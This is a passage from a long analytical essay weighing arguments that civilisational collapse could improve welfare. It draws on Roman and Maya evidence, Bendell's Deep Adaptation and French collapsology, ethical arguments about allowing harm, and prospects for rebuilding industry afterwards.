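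A smaller study of Gaul had similar results. In *Height and Health in Roman and Post-Roman Gaul, a Life Course Approach*, Quade and Gowland examined 844 skeletons, 156 from the Roman period and 688 from later. The later people had longer thigh bones and fewer defects in their tooth enamel, which form when illness or hunger interrupts a child's growth. But they had more cribra orbitalia, small holes in the eye sockets that doctors associate with anaemia, possibly because their diet had changed. All the Roman skeletons came from two urban cemeteries, whereas most of the later ones came from the countryside, so the differences may partly reflect where people lived rather than when. The Roman sample also leaves out the countryside, where roughly 90% of people lived even at Rome's height.

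Short skeletons can also be a sign that more children survived, a problem known as the osteological paradox. Suppose a disease kills half the children who catch it and stunts the rest. If better care saves them all but doesn't prevent the stunting, more stunted children will grow up and the average adult will be shorter.

### Devereaux's evidence from Roman goods

The historian Bret Devereaux considered a theory much like Kemp's before *Goliath's Curse* came out. In ACOUP's *Rome*, an essay on his blog, he calls it plausible but rejects it, concluding that the fall of the western empire was an "unmitigated disaster" for living conditions. His evidence comes mostly from archaeology:

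- Archaeologists who survey the countryside find far fewer settlements after the third or fourth century in most of the West, often less than half as many. One survey outside Rome found a fall of three-quarters. If people had simply left the cities for farms, the number of rural settlements should have risen.
- Estimates by the historian Bruce Frier give Italy 7.6 million people in AD 164, a number it did not reach again until about 1250. Gaul and Germany had about 9 million and did not regain that number until about 1200.
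- Deposits of animal bones in Italy, a sign of how much meat people ate, fell most sharply between 450 and 550. The average height of cattle dropped from 120 cm in Roman times to 112 cm in the early Middle Ages, below the 115.5 cm of the Iron Age.
- Pottery from a single centre in southern France had reached Scotland, Libya and Portugal, and ordinary households could buy imported pots. Later households had fewer such goods, and they lived under wood or thatch where many Romans had tiled roofs.

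Some of this evidence has weaknesses. Surveys probably exaggerate the loss of people because, as Devereaux acknowledges, wooden villages leave fewer traces than tiled villas. Fewer animal bones could also mean that there were fewer people, rather than that each person ate less meat. Smaller cattle are harder to explain by a fall in population, although a change in breeding could have contributed. Jongman and colleagues also divided the finds of storage jars and fine tableware around Nettuno, near Rome, by the estimated population. They found more of these goods per person in Roman times.

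Devereaux attributes the decline to the loss of trade. A farmer in southern Spain could grow mostly olives if ships reliably brought grain from elsewhere, which produced more than a mixed farm on the same land. When the shipping failed, the farmer had to grow everything the family needed, including crops that did badly in that soil. The same land then fed fewer people, even though farmers knew as much as before. Devereaux thinks the population fell mainly because malnourished mothers and infants died. Kemp treats such trade-dependent regions as an exception, but if Devereaux is right, they made up much of the western empire.

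Devereaux and Jongman's team disagree about how far to trust the bone evidence. Devereaux first cited a dataset in which thigh bones became much shorter in the fifth century, then added a correction when the larger study reversed this result. But he suspects that the new data leave out rich Romans, because wealthy families often cremated their dead, while later Christians of every class buried theirs.

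An invented example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose 10% of a population are rich and average 170 cm, and the rest average 164 cm. The skeletons would average 164.6 cm if everyone were buried, but 164 cm if the rich were cremated. If the rich switched from cremation to burial, people would look 0.6 cm taller even though nobody had grown. If the rich were 40% of the population, the false gain would be 2.4 cm. Jongman and colleagues doubt that Rome had such a large, healthy class missing from its graves. They also date the fashion for cremation mainly to before the middle of the first century, although it lasted longer in parts of Gaul. The bias therefore explains the low scores of the early empire better than the rapid rise from the fifth century.

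Most likely, later generations in the West grew up with less disease, but they were fewer and had less food and poorer homes. That was a gain for some people, but a much smaller one than one would infer from the skeletons alone.

### Survivors, migrants and the dead

Even a real rise in average welfare can hide a large loss. Suppose a town has 100 people, each with a welfare of 10. A collapse kills 40 of them, and the welfare of the other 60 rises to 12. The average, which now counts only the survivors, has risen by 20%, but the total has fallen by 28%, from 1,000 to 720. The survivors gained 120 units between them, while the people who died lost 400. Each survivor's welfare would have to rise to about 16.7 to keep the total at 1,000.

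Other histories could leave the same 60 people in the town:

| What happened | Welfare before | Average in the town afterwards | Total for everyone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 die and the survivors gain | 100 people at 10 | 12 | 720 |
| The 40 poorest die and nobody gains | 60 people at 12 and 40 at 7 | 12 | 720 |
| 40 move away and live at 9 elsewhere | 100 people at 10 | 12 | 1,080 |

An archaeologist who dug only in the town would find 60 people at 12 in every case. In the second row, the average rises even though the collapse helped nobody. In the third, the migrants are slightly worse off than before, but the total rises by 8%. Whether the collapse did more good than harm depends largely on what happened to the 40 people who disappeared.

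Archaeologists often cannot tell whether the inhabitants of Classic Maya cities died or moved away. Most of the great cities in the southern lowlands emptied during the ninth and tenth centuries. Archaeologists can count the abandoned houses and date the last pottery in them, but an empty house looks much the same whether its family starved or moved. If a city shrank from 10,000 people to 1,000, the missing 9,000 could have died within a few years or walked to another region. The city could also have shrunk that much without any single disaster, over about 230 years, if deaths and departures exceeded births and arrivals by 1% of the population each year.

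Some northern Maya cities, such as Chichen Itza, grew during part of this period, which fits migration but does not show how many southerners reached them. Chemical traces in teeth can show where a person grew up, but people who settled in scattered wooden houses would have left little to find. Kemp explains that other methods also give ambiguous results. A loss of genetic diversity can mean that many people died or that a small group split off and moved, and a smaller census can mean that officials stopped counting.

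Kemp thinks most of the missing people in past collapses moved rather than died. The Syrian civil war killed about 656,500 people and displaced about 14 million, more than 20 times as many. The city of Rome shrank from around a million people to around 30,000, and many residents left after the free grain stopped. The argument is good for cities but weaker for whole regions, because the surveys Devereaux cites found fewer people in the countryside too. This uncertainty matters a great deal for the Late Bronze Age, where the rise in height is one of Kemp's best pieces of evidence. Estimates of the population loss in Greece run from 40% to 60%. Kemp considers such figures likely exaggerated, but if deaths made up even half of that loss, the average height of later Greeks leaves out many victims.

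### Why the same gains are unlikely today

Kemp himself expects a modern collapse to be far worse. He titled a 2019 essay *Civilisational collapse has a bright past – but a dark future*, and he now warns against welcoming a collapse or trying to hasten one. He also proposes a "Somalia-Denmark rule", under which a state's collapse is worse for its citizens the more it helps them and the more they rely on it. Collapse let Roman peasants keep grain they would have paid in tax. It would also let Danes keep their tax money, but they would lose the hospitals, schools and pensions it pays for.

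Past survivors could also feed themselves in ways that few people can now. Nine in ten Romans lived in the country, and many had land, seed and animals. Today only about a quarter of the world's workers farm, and in rich countries a few in a hundred do. An office worker who turned to subsistence farming would have to find land, tools and seed, learn to farm, and have enough food to last until the first harvest. Kemp doesn't advocate a return to hunting and gathering, which he told Wismayer would require "multiple planet Earths".

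The farmers who remain depend on industry for diesel to run their tractors and for synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, which factories make mostly from natural gas. By common estimates, crops grown with this fertiliser feed about half the world's population, or some 4 billion people. They would not all starve if the factories stopped, because some nitrogen would remain in the soil, farmers could plant more beans and clover, and people could eat grain that now goes to livestock. But clover takes seasons to enrich a field, and without fuel to move grain from farms to cities, there could be famine in one region even if the next had enough food.

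The health benefits of leaving the city would probably disappear as well. Roman cities made people ill because they were crowded and dirty, and nobody understood infection. Modern cities are crowded too, but sewers, clean water and vaccines keep most people in them healthy. A collapse would take away those protections while the cities were still full. Unlike the Romans, survivors would know about germs, so they could boil water and dig latrines away from wells if they had the fuel and space.

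A modern collapse is also less likely to raise wages. After the Black Death, farmers could abandon poor fields and work the best ones, so each of them produced more. An electrician today produces very little without a working grid, cable factories and customers who can pay. Losing a third of the workforce could therefore make the remaining workers less productive. In a passage quoted in The Irish Times, Kemp speculates that a plague like the Black Death would probably break modern society in a way it did not break medieval Europe.

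The scale of a collapse matters even more. Most of the displaced Syrians survived because they could reach safer parts of Syria or other countries that still had food, and because foreign aid could reach them. When past empires collapsed, their neighbours usually remained intact, or people at least had land to go to. If most countries failed together, people leaving a hungry city would find hunger elsewhere too, and nobody could send help. The ratio of 20 displaced people to each death comes from a local disaster, and we have no good reason to expect it in a global one. Even Somalis, who gained from the end of a bad government, would lose the foreign trade and aid that helped them live without a government.

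Nuclear weapons would also remain. Nine countries hold roughly 12,000 warheads, and Kemp puts thermonuclear weapons at 50 trillion times the power of a bow and arrow. He attributes the killing in a collapse mainly to soldiers and former soldiers competing to build new states. If he is right, the danger is greater, because some of these soldiers may now command nuclear bases. A state's failure doesn't have to lead to nuclear war. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without anyone using its weapons, and a faction that seized warheads would struggle to use them without launch codes and regular maintenance. But the Soviet successor states still had working governments, paid officers and foreign countries willing to help them secure the weapons. In a worldwide collapse, nuclear-armed states might have none of these.

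## Arguments for letting a collapse happen

Most writers who accept a modern collapse expect it to be terrible. They accept it because they think it is coming anyway, and some add that people could build something better afterwards.

### Deep Adaptation and collapsology

In *Deep Adaptation*, Bendell (2018) told his colleagues in sustainability management that they could no longer assume people would slow climate change enough to save industrial civilisation. He wrote the paper for a management journal but would not make the changes its reviewers wanted, so he published it through his university. The paper had more than half a million downloads within a year and influenced the climate protest movement Extinction Rebellion.

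Bendell defines collapse as an uneven ending of people's normal sources of food, shelter, security, pleasure, identity and meaning. This is broader than the capacity definition, because a society could lose its usual pleasures and identities and still feed everyone. He reads the evidence as pointing to "inevitable collapse, probable catastrophe and possible extinction", though his 2020 revision says that the paper does not prove collapse to be inevitable. He suggests that people prepare by discussing four questions:

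- Resilience: what do we most want to keep?
- Relinquishment: what should we give up so as not to make matters worse? Examples are homes on low coastlines and factories that a disaster could make dangerous.
- Restoration: what older practices could help, such as eating what is in season?
- Reconciliation: with whom and with what should we make peace, given that we will all die?

People could ask all four questions and still try to prevent a collapse. In openDemocracy's *To criticise Deep Adaptation, start here*, Bendell replies to critics by pointing out that his paper called cutting emissions and removing carbon from the air "more critical than ever". He thinks these measures can reduce the harm but can't save industrial society.

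In *Breaking Together*, Bendell (2023) goes further and says he was wrong to call collapse inevitable, because it had already begun before 2016. His evidence includes declines since 2016 in measures such as life expectancy, health, earnings and education, on every inhabited continent. These declines are not a collapse under the capacity definition, since most people still have food, water and security. The book also warns that frightened governments may become authoritarian, and it argues for keeping personal freedom while other things fail.

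In France, Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens started collapsology with their 2015 bestseller *How Everything Can Collapse*. According to The New York Review of Books, they distinguish limits that people can cross with terrible consequences, such as 2°C of warming, from limits that nobody can cross, such as the finite supply of the rare metals used in wind and solar power. They consider collapse the most probable outcome but not a certain one. Yves Cochet, who is more certain, told the magazine that the French Republic and the European Union will not exist by 2035, and that people should prepare self-reliant regions of a few thousand inhabitants each.

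None of these writers claims that the breakdown itself would be pleasant. Servigne and his co-authors cite the alcoholism, murders and suicides that followed the end of the Soviet Union. They want people to prepare emotionally so that the next collapse causes less of this harm.

### "Nobody can stop it"

The main argument for acceptance is short:

1. Nobody can prevent the collapse of industrial society.
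2. People should not spend effort on something impossible when the same effort could reduce suffering.
3. Therefore, they should spend their effort on adapting to collapse.

The advice not to put effort into preventing collapse is sensible if nobody can prevent it. If a dam is certain to burst tonight, the villagers below should leave, not pile up sandbags. But the history of past states and the models of resource use do not establish that collapse is unpreventable.

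In 2018 Bendell rested that claim mainly on climate science. Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt (2020), in *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation*, checked his evidence. They belonged to the climate movement themselves and thought that some form of collapse was plausible if governments failed to act, but they found serious mistakes:

- Bendell relied on one scientist, Peter Wadhams, who expected the Arctic Ocean to lose all its summer ice within a few years and thereby add half as much warming again as carbon dioxide had caused. That would be about 0.4°C. Other research put the effect of ice-free summers at about 0.15°C, and the summer ice outlasted Wadhams's deadline of 2018.
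- Bendell feared a runaway release of methane from the Arctic. Permafrost and the seabed there release about 2 to 10 million tons a year, while fossil fuels release around 100 million.
- His supporters later cited research on "tipping cascades", in which one change in the climate sets off the next. The researchers who proposed the idea thought such a cascade might begin at 2°C of warming or more, and would take centuries or millennia.

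Nicholas and colleagues also say Bendell treats "non-linear" as if it meant "unstoppable". Covid-19 spread exponentially at first, but people slowed it by keeping apart.

Bendell says their article misrepresents his paper in 26 places. For example, he denies having claimed that the Arctic seabed was already releasing significant amounts of methane. He also argues that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, has repeatedly underestimated how fast the climate would change. He has a point about the speed of warming. His paper cited research that expected warming to reach 1.5°C by about 2030, and 2024 was already about that warm, although one hot year is not a long-term average. But rapid warming does not by itself show that societies will collapse, and Bendell admits he has not proved that they will.

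If he claims only that collapse is very likely, the argument no longer works, because people can have good reason to reduce a risk they can't remove. If a collapse would kill 4 billion people, and prevention could at most cut its probability from 90% to 85%, prevention would still save 200 million lives on average. Adaptation might save more for the same money, but people would have to compare the costs and benefits of particular measures to find out. Many measures serve both purposes. A grain reserve, for example, makes a collapse less likely and feeds people if one happens.

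Collapse also comes in degrees, as Nicholas and colleagues stress. People who failed to prevent a food crisis in ten countries might still prevent one in twenty others.

Critics also argue that fatalism is self-fulfilling. Suppose the chance of collapse is 20% if most people try to prevent it and 60% if most people give up. Persuading everyone that collapse is certain would then triple the risk. If collapse followed, the prediction would seem correct, even though collapse wasn't certain when the prediction was made. A critic of Bendell quoted by Resilience worries that preparing for doom distracts people from changing politics and the economy.

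The evidence is mixed on whether expecting collapse discourages people from acting. Nicholas and colleagues cite a survey of 50,000 people in which those who thought climate change was unstoppable were less likely to act against it or support climate policies. Bendell cites an early study in which people who expected a collapse were more likely to lead in their communities. Neither result shows that the belief caused the behaviour. People who dislike fuel taxes may prefer to believe that the taxes are useless, and people who already run local groups may be more likely to read about collapse. Some of Bendell's readers left their jobs to join Extinction Rebellion, so his message doesn't stop everyone from acting.

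Bendell answers that people can do what is right whether or not it will work. He also defends despair, comparing it to a terminal diagnosis that leads a patient to rethink what matters. This may well be good advice for someone who is dying, but a patient who wrongly believed a treatable cancer was terminal could reach the same peace of mind, refuse treatment and die as a result.

### "A better society can follow"

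Some accepting writers also see an opportunity:

1. After industrial society collapses, people can build smaller, more equal and more sustainable communities.
2. They can't build them on a large scale now, because the present system is too strong to reform.
3. Therefore, a collapse is the most likely route to a better society, and the gain may outweigh the suffering.

Cochet imagines people who travel by horse and cart, eat local food, make their own clothes and govern themselves in small communities. Servigne and his co-authors expect mutual aid to replace selfishness. They have some evidence, because most people behave calmly and generously after a disaster. But *Ethical implications of anticipating and witnessing societal collapse* (Leighton and Bendell, 2022) also quotes Servigne and Stevens's warning that in a civil war, ordinary people can quickly commit "the most barbaric acts". People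 who share food after a flood usually expect relief trucks within days, but after a collapse they would not know whether help was coming.

A collapse might also fail to make room for anything new. The writer Jonathan Neale, a critic of Bendell, expects climate breakdown to bring tanks onto the streets and soldiers or fascists to power. Whoever controlled the weapons, fuel and grain at the start would have a great advantage over villagers growing their own food. When The New York Review of Books asked Cochet about billionaires building fortified retreats in New Zealand, he replied that there would be "no bourgeoisie of the collapse". The interviewer was not convinced and feared that the rich and powerful would be fine.

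Cochet's supporters could answer that the present system is also unjust, and that a collapse would at least give people a chance to change it. Past collapses freed some farmers from taxes and forced labour, but most of those farmers could already feed themselves. If people can't agree to share land and power while food is plentiful, they may find it even harder when they are hungry.

The political theorist Joe Davidson offers "two cheers" for the idea that collapse is highly likely and may lead to a better world. He accepts most objections to it as a forecast and as a political strategy, but defends it as something close to science fiction. A good science fiction story describes an unfamiliar world that could still arise from ours, and changes how the reader sees ordinary life. Someone who has imagined dry taps and empty supermarkets notices how much their comfort depends on soil, fuel and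 a stable climate. Readers who picture Cochet's villages are reminded that people could live in other ways.

This is a good reason to imagine a collapse, but not to let one happen, since readers can learn the same lesson from a novel without anyone suffering. Corinne Morel Darleux, a French writer sympathetic to collapsology, draws a more useful conclusion: small, sustainable communities are worth building whether or not a collapse comes. If she is right, people can start building them now, so the hope of a better society is no longer a reason to wait for a collapse.

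### "Collapse is natural"

Servigne and Stevens describe history as a pendulum. People live in balance with nature, then gather in large states, exhaust the land and are forced back again. A reader could turn this picture into an argument:

1. Civilisations naturally grow and die.
2. People should not resist what is natural.
3. Therefore, they should let industrial civilisation die.

John Stuart Mill answered arguments of this kind in his essay "Nature", published in 1874, after his death. He distinguished two meanings of the word. In one, nature is everything that happens, including everything people do. A collapse would then be natural, but so would preventing it, and the advice to follow nature would rule out nothing.

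In the other sense, nature is whatever happens without deliberate human action. Leaving nature alone would then mean giving up ploughing, clothing, lightning rods and flood embankments. Mill added that nature constantly kills and tortures in ways that we would hang a person for. Smallpox was natural, and hardly anyone regrets its eradication.

A modern collapse would result from people's decisions to burn coal, ban grain exports, start wars or neglect power grids, so it would not be natural in the sense of happening without human action. Cochet himself says that people cause all the events leading to collapse, although he thinks they can change the course of those events only slightly.

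A supporter of letting a collapse happen could reply that nobody chooses the overall outcome. In a bank run, each customer has a sensible reason to withdraw money, but together they ruin the bank, which none of them wanted. To the customers, the run may feel beyond anyone's control. But governments learned to prevent most bank runs by insuring deposits, which removes each customer's reason to hurry.

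The appeal to nature is right on one point, that material growth can't continue forever on a finite planet. But this limit doesn't determine how growth ends. If a population is too large for its food supply, it can shrink to a sustainable size over several generations because people have fewer children, or in one year because people starve.

### "A later fall would be worse"

Another argument comes from a paper on a different subject, *AI Safety*, in which Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks a friend for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her falling. If the friend gives it to her, the fall may kill her rather than just break some bones. The philosophers use this case to argue that making AI safer could be harmful if it only postpones a failure until AI is more powerful. They present this conclusion as a puzzle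 because they find it highly implausible.

The same structure fits industrial society:

1. Industrial society will certainly collapse.
2. The longer it grows first, the more people will depend on it, and the worse the collapse will be.
3. Preventive measures postpone the collapse but do not remove it.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.
5. Therefore, they should not take preventive measures.

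This would be a serious argument if collapse were certain. A collapse that killed 2 billion people now would be less deadly than one that killed 6 billion later. Even then, comparing death tolls ignores that postponing the collapse by a century would give nearly everyone now alive time to live a full life.

If the later collapse is uncertain, the argument depends on three numbers: *L*, the number of people who would die in a collapse now; *H*, the number who would die in a later one; and *p*, the chance that the later one happens despite efforts to prevent it. Trying to prevent collapse leads to *pH* deaths on average, and accepting it now leads to *L*. Prevention is therefore better whenever *p* is less than *L*/*H*.

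| Deaths in a collapse now | Deaths in a later collapse | Prevention saves lives on average if the chance of the later collapse is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 6 billion | 33% |
| 4 billion | 6 billion | 67% |
| 5 billion | 6 billion | 83% |
| 6 billion | 6 billion | 100% |

The bottom rows matter most. Cappelen and colleagues note that once a climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, extra height makes no difference. Most people already depend on fuel, fertiliser and trade, so industrial society is probably near that height. Anyone who uses the climbing argument has to believe that a collapse today would be fairly mild, and the evidence is against it. (A later disaster could still be much worse if it caused extinction, which is why some people hope that an early collapse would delay dangerous technology.)

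Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to expect AI to fail eventually: safety measures depend on fallible people, near-perfect safety takes much finer control than destruction does, and danger will sometimes exceed safety even if the two stay evenly matched on average. Societies face similar problems. But an AI system's power to do harm might keep growing without limit, while a society can choose to depend less on fragile supplies. Some collapsologists recommend this form of prevention when they say that each step away from industrial society lowers the height of the fall.

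Many preventive measures, such as food reserves and spare parts for the power grid, would also limit the damage if a collapse began. They are less like chalk than like the handles that Cappelen and colleagues imagine fixing to the rock, which make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she slips. Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles could be a great idea even if she climbs higher because of them.

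Another of their examples shows the danger of looking only at the next disaster. A terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths will fall from 432,000 to 430,000, so you should save the village. Similarly, preventing a famine in one country is worthwhile even if a global collapse will follow, unless preventing the famine makes the collapse much worse. Cappelen and colleagues answer that losing the village might prompt people to protect the town. That can happen, but governments can also learn from the disasters they fail to prevent, so they don't need to permit an extra one.

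### Causing harm and allowing it

Bendell and the collapsologists would allow a collapse rather than cause one, and most people think this makes a moral difference. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver rushing to save five people. He may leave one other person to die if stopping to help would mean the five die, but he may not run over someone trapped on the road ahead, even though one person dies and five live in both cases.

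The distinction between killing people and letting them die does not excuse every failure to help. If nobody else were in danger, a driver who left a dying person at the roadside to save himself ten minutes would do something terrible. People who let others die need a good excuse, such as that they could not help, that helping would have required far too great a sacrifice, or that they had more urgent lives to save. Nobody has shown that a collapse is impossible to prevent. Grain reserves and emission cuts are expensive, but that is a small sacrifice compared with billions of deaths. And most of the people whom a collapse might benefit are not yet born, so they are not in more urgent need of saving.

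Much of what people call letting collapse happen would also involve doing harm. A factory owner who decides that a river is doomed and stops looking for a cleaner way to make paint is still poisoning the river. A rich country that gave up on cutting emissions and went on burning coal would also be adding to the damage. Nicholas and colleagues similarly argue that people who assume the Amazon rainforest is bound to die may overlook those who are destroying it.

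Governments have a further duty because they have encouraged people to rely on them. A lifeguard who walks past a drowning swimmer behaves even worse than a stranger who does the same, because people swam there knowing a lifeguard was on duty.

The moral case against deliberately causing a collapse is even stronger. Anyone who caused one would kill people who might otherwise have lived, and would use their deaths as a means to a society that might never appear. They would also take away everyone else's chance to prevent the disaster, and could not undo it if they were wrong. Bendell dismisses violent revolt as nonsense. But someone who thinks a better future would justify letting billions of people die has little basis for rejecting mass killing except the distinction between killing and letting die, which is a good reason to distrust the argument from renewal.

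### Who would die first, and whether they agreed

The first people to die in a modern collapse would probably include newborn babies, frail old people, and patients who need insulin or dialysis. One episode of *L'Effondrement*, a French television series about collapse, is set in a retirement home where food deliveries have stopped. The residents cannot join a self-sufficient commune. Most of the staff have left, and one carer has to decide whether to stay.

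Nobody has asked people like them whether they accept a collapse. Bendell cites research in which about half of British and French people expected one within 20 years, but people can expect a collapse without accepting it. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's people to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. By the same standard, a decision to stop preventing collapse would need their consent too.

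Prevention also burdens people who haven't agreed to it. When the French government tried to raise the tax on diesel in 2018, the Gilets Jaunes, or yellow vests, protested because the tax fell hardest on people who lived far from public transport. But a government can repeal an unfair tax or compensate those who pay it, while it has no way to compensate people who die in a collapse.

Bendell objects that the present system already sacrifices people without their consent. In his notes on the critics' article, he writes that the end of industrial consumer societies would not be "doom" for the hundreds of millions who suffer under them. He is right that the world economy treats many people badly. But a badly paid garment worker may still buy imported rice with her wages, and a collapse would take away both. Leighton and Bendell themselves describe the idea that collapse would free the oppressed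 as "highly uncertain".

The climate change that the collapse writers fear would also hit poor countries hard, although they did least to cause it. Nicholas and colleagues point out that India emits at most a seventh as much carbon dioxide per person as the United States. They say that if rich people respond by preparing their own communities, the result is close to "lifeboat ethics", in which people already in the boat look after themselves. Bendell accepts part of this criticism. He says that most people in the Deep Adaptation movement are middle-class members of consumer societies, and he sees a risk that the movement will mainly sell comfort to the privileged.

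*Jem Bendell's Deep Adaptation as Anti-Perspectivism*, from the P2P Foundation, uses a distinction by the journalist David Roberts to explain why the choice between prevention and adaptation is partly a choice about whom to help. Emission cuts benefit people worldwide, while adaptation can protect a single town. Suppose each dollar a country spends on cutting emissions prevents $3 of damage worldwide, but only 3 cents of that damage would have occurred at home. If a dollar spent on a sea wall prevents $1.50 of damage at home, a selfish government will build the wall, even though cutting emissions would do twice as much good. Poor countries also need sea walls, and rich countries could pay for them.

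### People who do not yet exist

So far, the case against acceptance has mostly concerned people alive today. Ord argues in *The Precipice* that people who see no value in adding future lives should still want to prevent a collapse of civilisation, so disagreements about population ethics matter less than they seem to. Aird, in *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics*, gives three replies:

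- Preventing collapse is less important than preventing extinction, so agreement about collapse leaves a larger disagreement in place.
- Some people accept an "asymmetry", on which we have reason not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones. If life after a collapse were still worth living, they might see little need to prevent it for the sake of future generations.
- A collapsed civilisation might soon either recover fully or die out, in which case collapse would seldom be a lasting state.

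These are good replies to Ord, but they don't help the case for acceptance much. Suppose a collapse kills 4 billion people, and for the next thousand years their successors live poor but worthwhile lives. Someone who accepts the asymmetry must still count the 4 billion deaths in full, even if they may ignore the thousand years of poverty because the people who live through it are glad to be alive and would not otherwise have existed.

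Leighton and Bendell also discuss suffering-focused ethics, on which suffering is the problem and the absence of people is not bad in itself. Someone with this view might welcome a smaller future population because fewer people would suffer. But the collapse would cause enormous suffering, and later generations might have to live without anaesthetics, vaccines or reliable harvests. If only the number of sufferers mattered, painless extinction would be even better, and few people accept that.

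Accepting a collapse is easiest to defend on the impersonal view, which allows a very large future to outweigh even billions of deaths. If humanity could have a future of 1 trillion good lives, a collapse that killed 4 billion people but raised the chance of that future by more than 0.4 percentage points would do more good than harm on average. If it instead lowered the chance by 0.4 points, it would be twice as bad as the deaths alone. Nobody can measure an effect that small, or even say with confidence whether it would be positive or negative. The effect depends largely on whether the survivors could rebuild and whether they would be wiser than before.

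## Whether civilisation would recover, and whether a second attempt would be safer

Rebuilding a technological civilisation after a worldwide collapse would require enough people to survive, feed themselves, keep or relearn what their ancestors knew, and find the energy and metals to restart industry. Hardly anyone has studied whether survivors could do this. According to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, no university has a department for the subject, and Rodriguez may have spent more time on it than anyone else. She worked with Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation from scratch, and drew on research by Haydn Belfield, who has written about collapse and recovery.

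### Enough survivors

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Rodriguez considers three disasters and asks whether humanity would die out within about a generation if the world's food, water, power and transport systems then failed.

| Killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
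| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure and a harsher winter | Fairly unlikely |

She expects survivors to live at first on what remains in shops and grain stores. These supplies might last between one and ten years, which would give people who had never farmed some time to learn. That would help the species survive, but even in the mildest case, with 4 billion people alive after the initial disaster, she expects only tens of millions to survive indefinitely if the modern systems stay down.

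Her main argument is that the survivors would be scattered. Suppose 8 million people live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance rises to 45%, but a 99% chance of dying out is hard to believe for groups that large.

Rodriguez acknowledges that the assumption of independence matters a great deal. If there is a 5% chance that a disease or a long winter kills every group, the risk of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are.

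People can also starve in places where others live well. More than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. But between 1 and 2 billion people today are subsistence farmers, and Rodriguez thinks more than 50 million of them could keep feeding themselves after a disaster that killed half of humanity. A group of 100 to 1,000 people may have enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000. Her research was quick (she spent 5 to 10 hours on how people would live without modern food and water), but her conclusion doesn't depend on precise figures, because so few survivors would be enough.

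### Food and knowledge

People in several parts of the world invented farming independently after the climate became stable, about 11,700 years ago, so its invention probably didn't depend on rare luck. In her draft on technological recovery, Rodriguez adds that survivors would have a head start. They could take seeds from vaults, potassium from wood ash, nitrogen from manure and phosphorus from crushed bones. If they rotated their crops and made decent tools, one farmer might feed five other people, who could then become smiths, teachers or doctors.

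The climate could prevent recovery. Rodriguez wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020. When she published it more than two years later, she warned that parts were probably wrong and said she had become more pessimistic. Her biggest reason was that extreme global warming might last for hundreds of thousands of years and make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. Hunger can also keep people from adopting better farming methods. If a village has just enough grain to last until the next harvest, nobody will risk a field on an untested method, even one that would double the yield.

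With books, survivors could avoid many such experiments and wouldn't have to rediscover germs, crop rotation or electromagnetism. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, of which some 700,000 are in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. Rodriguez thinks about 80,000 are in very dry countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war, and books there could last for centuries.

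But people have lost useful skills before. Europeans mostly stopped making concrete after the fall of Rome and didn't master it again until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing. Islanders in Vanuatu forgot how to build seaworthy canoes. Small populations are especially vulnerable because most pupils learn a craft slightly less well than their teacher, and a small group has few exceptional pupils to make up the loss. A manual can explain how steel is made, but making it well takes practice. Survivors would probably keep the simple knowledge that saves most lives, such as boiling water and washing hands, but lose many of the skills needed for advanced industry.

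### Coal, oil and ores

Industry is the hardest stage to be confident about because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. Some historians think that Rome or Song China could have industrialised with better luck. Song China had blast furnaces, movable type and water-powered textile machines by the eleventh and twelfth centuries. Others think Britain needed an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonies and a culture that rewarded invention. The absence of a second industrial revolution doesn't show who is right, because British methods spread through trade before anyone else had time to industrialise on their own.

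A second industrial revolution would also start with fewer resources, because people have already extracted much of the coal, oil and metal ore that simple tools can reach. Dartnell concluded in a 2015 essay that reindustrialising without fossil fuels would be difficult. MacAskill (2022), a philosopher who has also written about recovery, recommended the essay as the only other detailed treatment he knew. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, he roughly estimates the chance of recovery at 95% with usable coal and 90% without it.

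Rodriguez is fairly optimistic about coal. In 2018 a single surface mine in the United States, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons, twice as much as all of Britain produced in 1850. Survivors wouldn't need advanced technology to dig there. However, companies are still emptying such mines, so a collapse in 2100 might leave far less coal within easy reach than a collapse today would.

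She suggests charcoal as a supplement, but if a hectare of managed woodland yields a ton of charcoal a year, replacing Britain's 1850 coal output would take about 50 million hectares, more than twice the area of Great Britain. A small population surrounded by abandoned farmland might have that much forest, but it would still need people to cut and carry the wood.

Wind and water could supply much of the electricity. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, a little more than the total energy use of one average European. People would also need intense heat to make steel, bricks and cement. They could run a few vehicles on wood gas or alcohol instead of oil, as many Europeans ran theirs on gas during the world wars, but fuel for a modern fleet would take an enormous area of crops.

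Survivors could get metal by melting down cars and girders, without mining or smelting ore. They might also find precision screws, which took earlier engineers 200 to 300 years to perfect and which people can use to make more screws. But *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (Arepo, 2025) estimates that much of the metal people have ever refined would corrode into thinly scattered particles within perhaps 500 years. Survivors who rebuilt within a century or two could rely on scrap, while those who took a thousand years would have little scrap and poorer ores than their ancestors had.

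Depletion is therefore a serious obstacle, but nobody has shown that it would be permanent. It would be worse after a second or third collapse than after the first.

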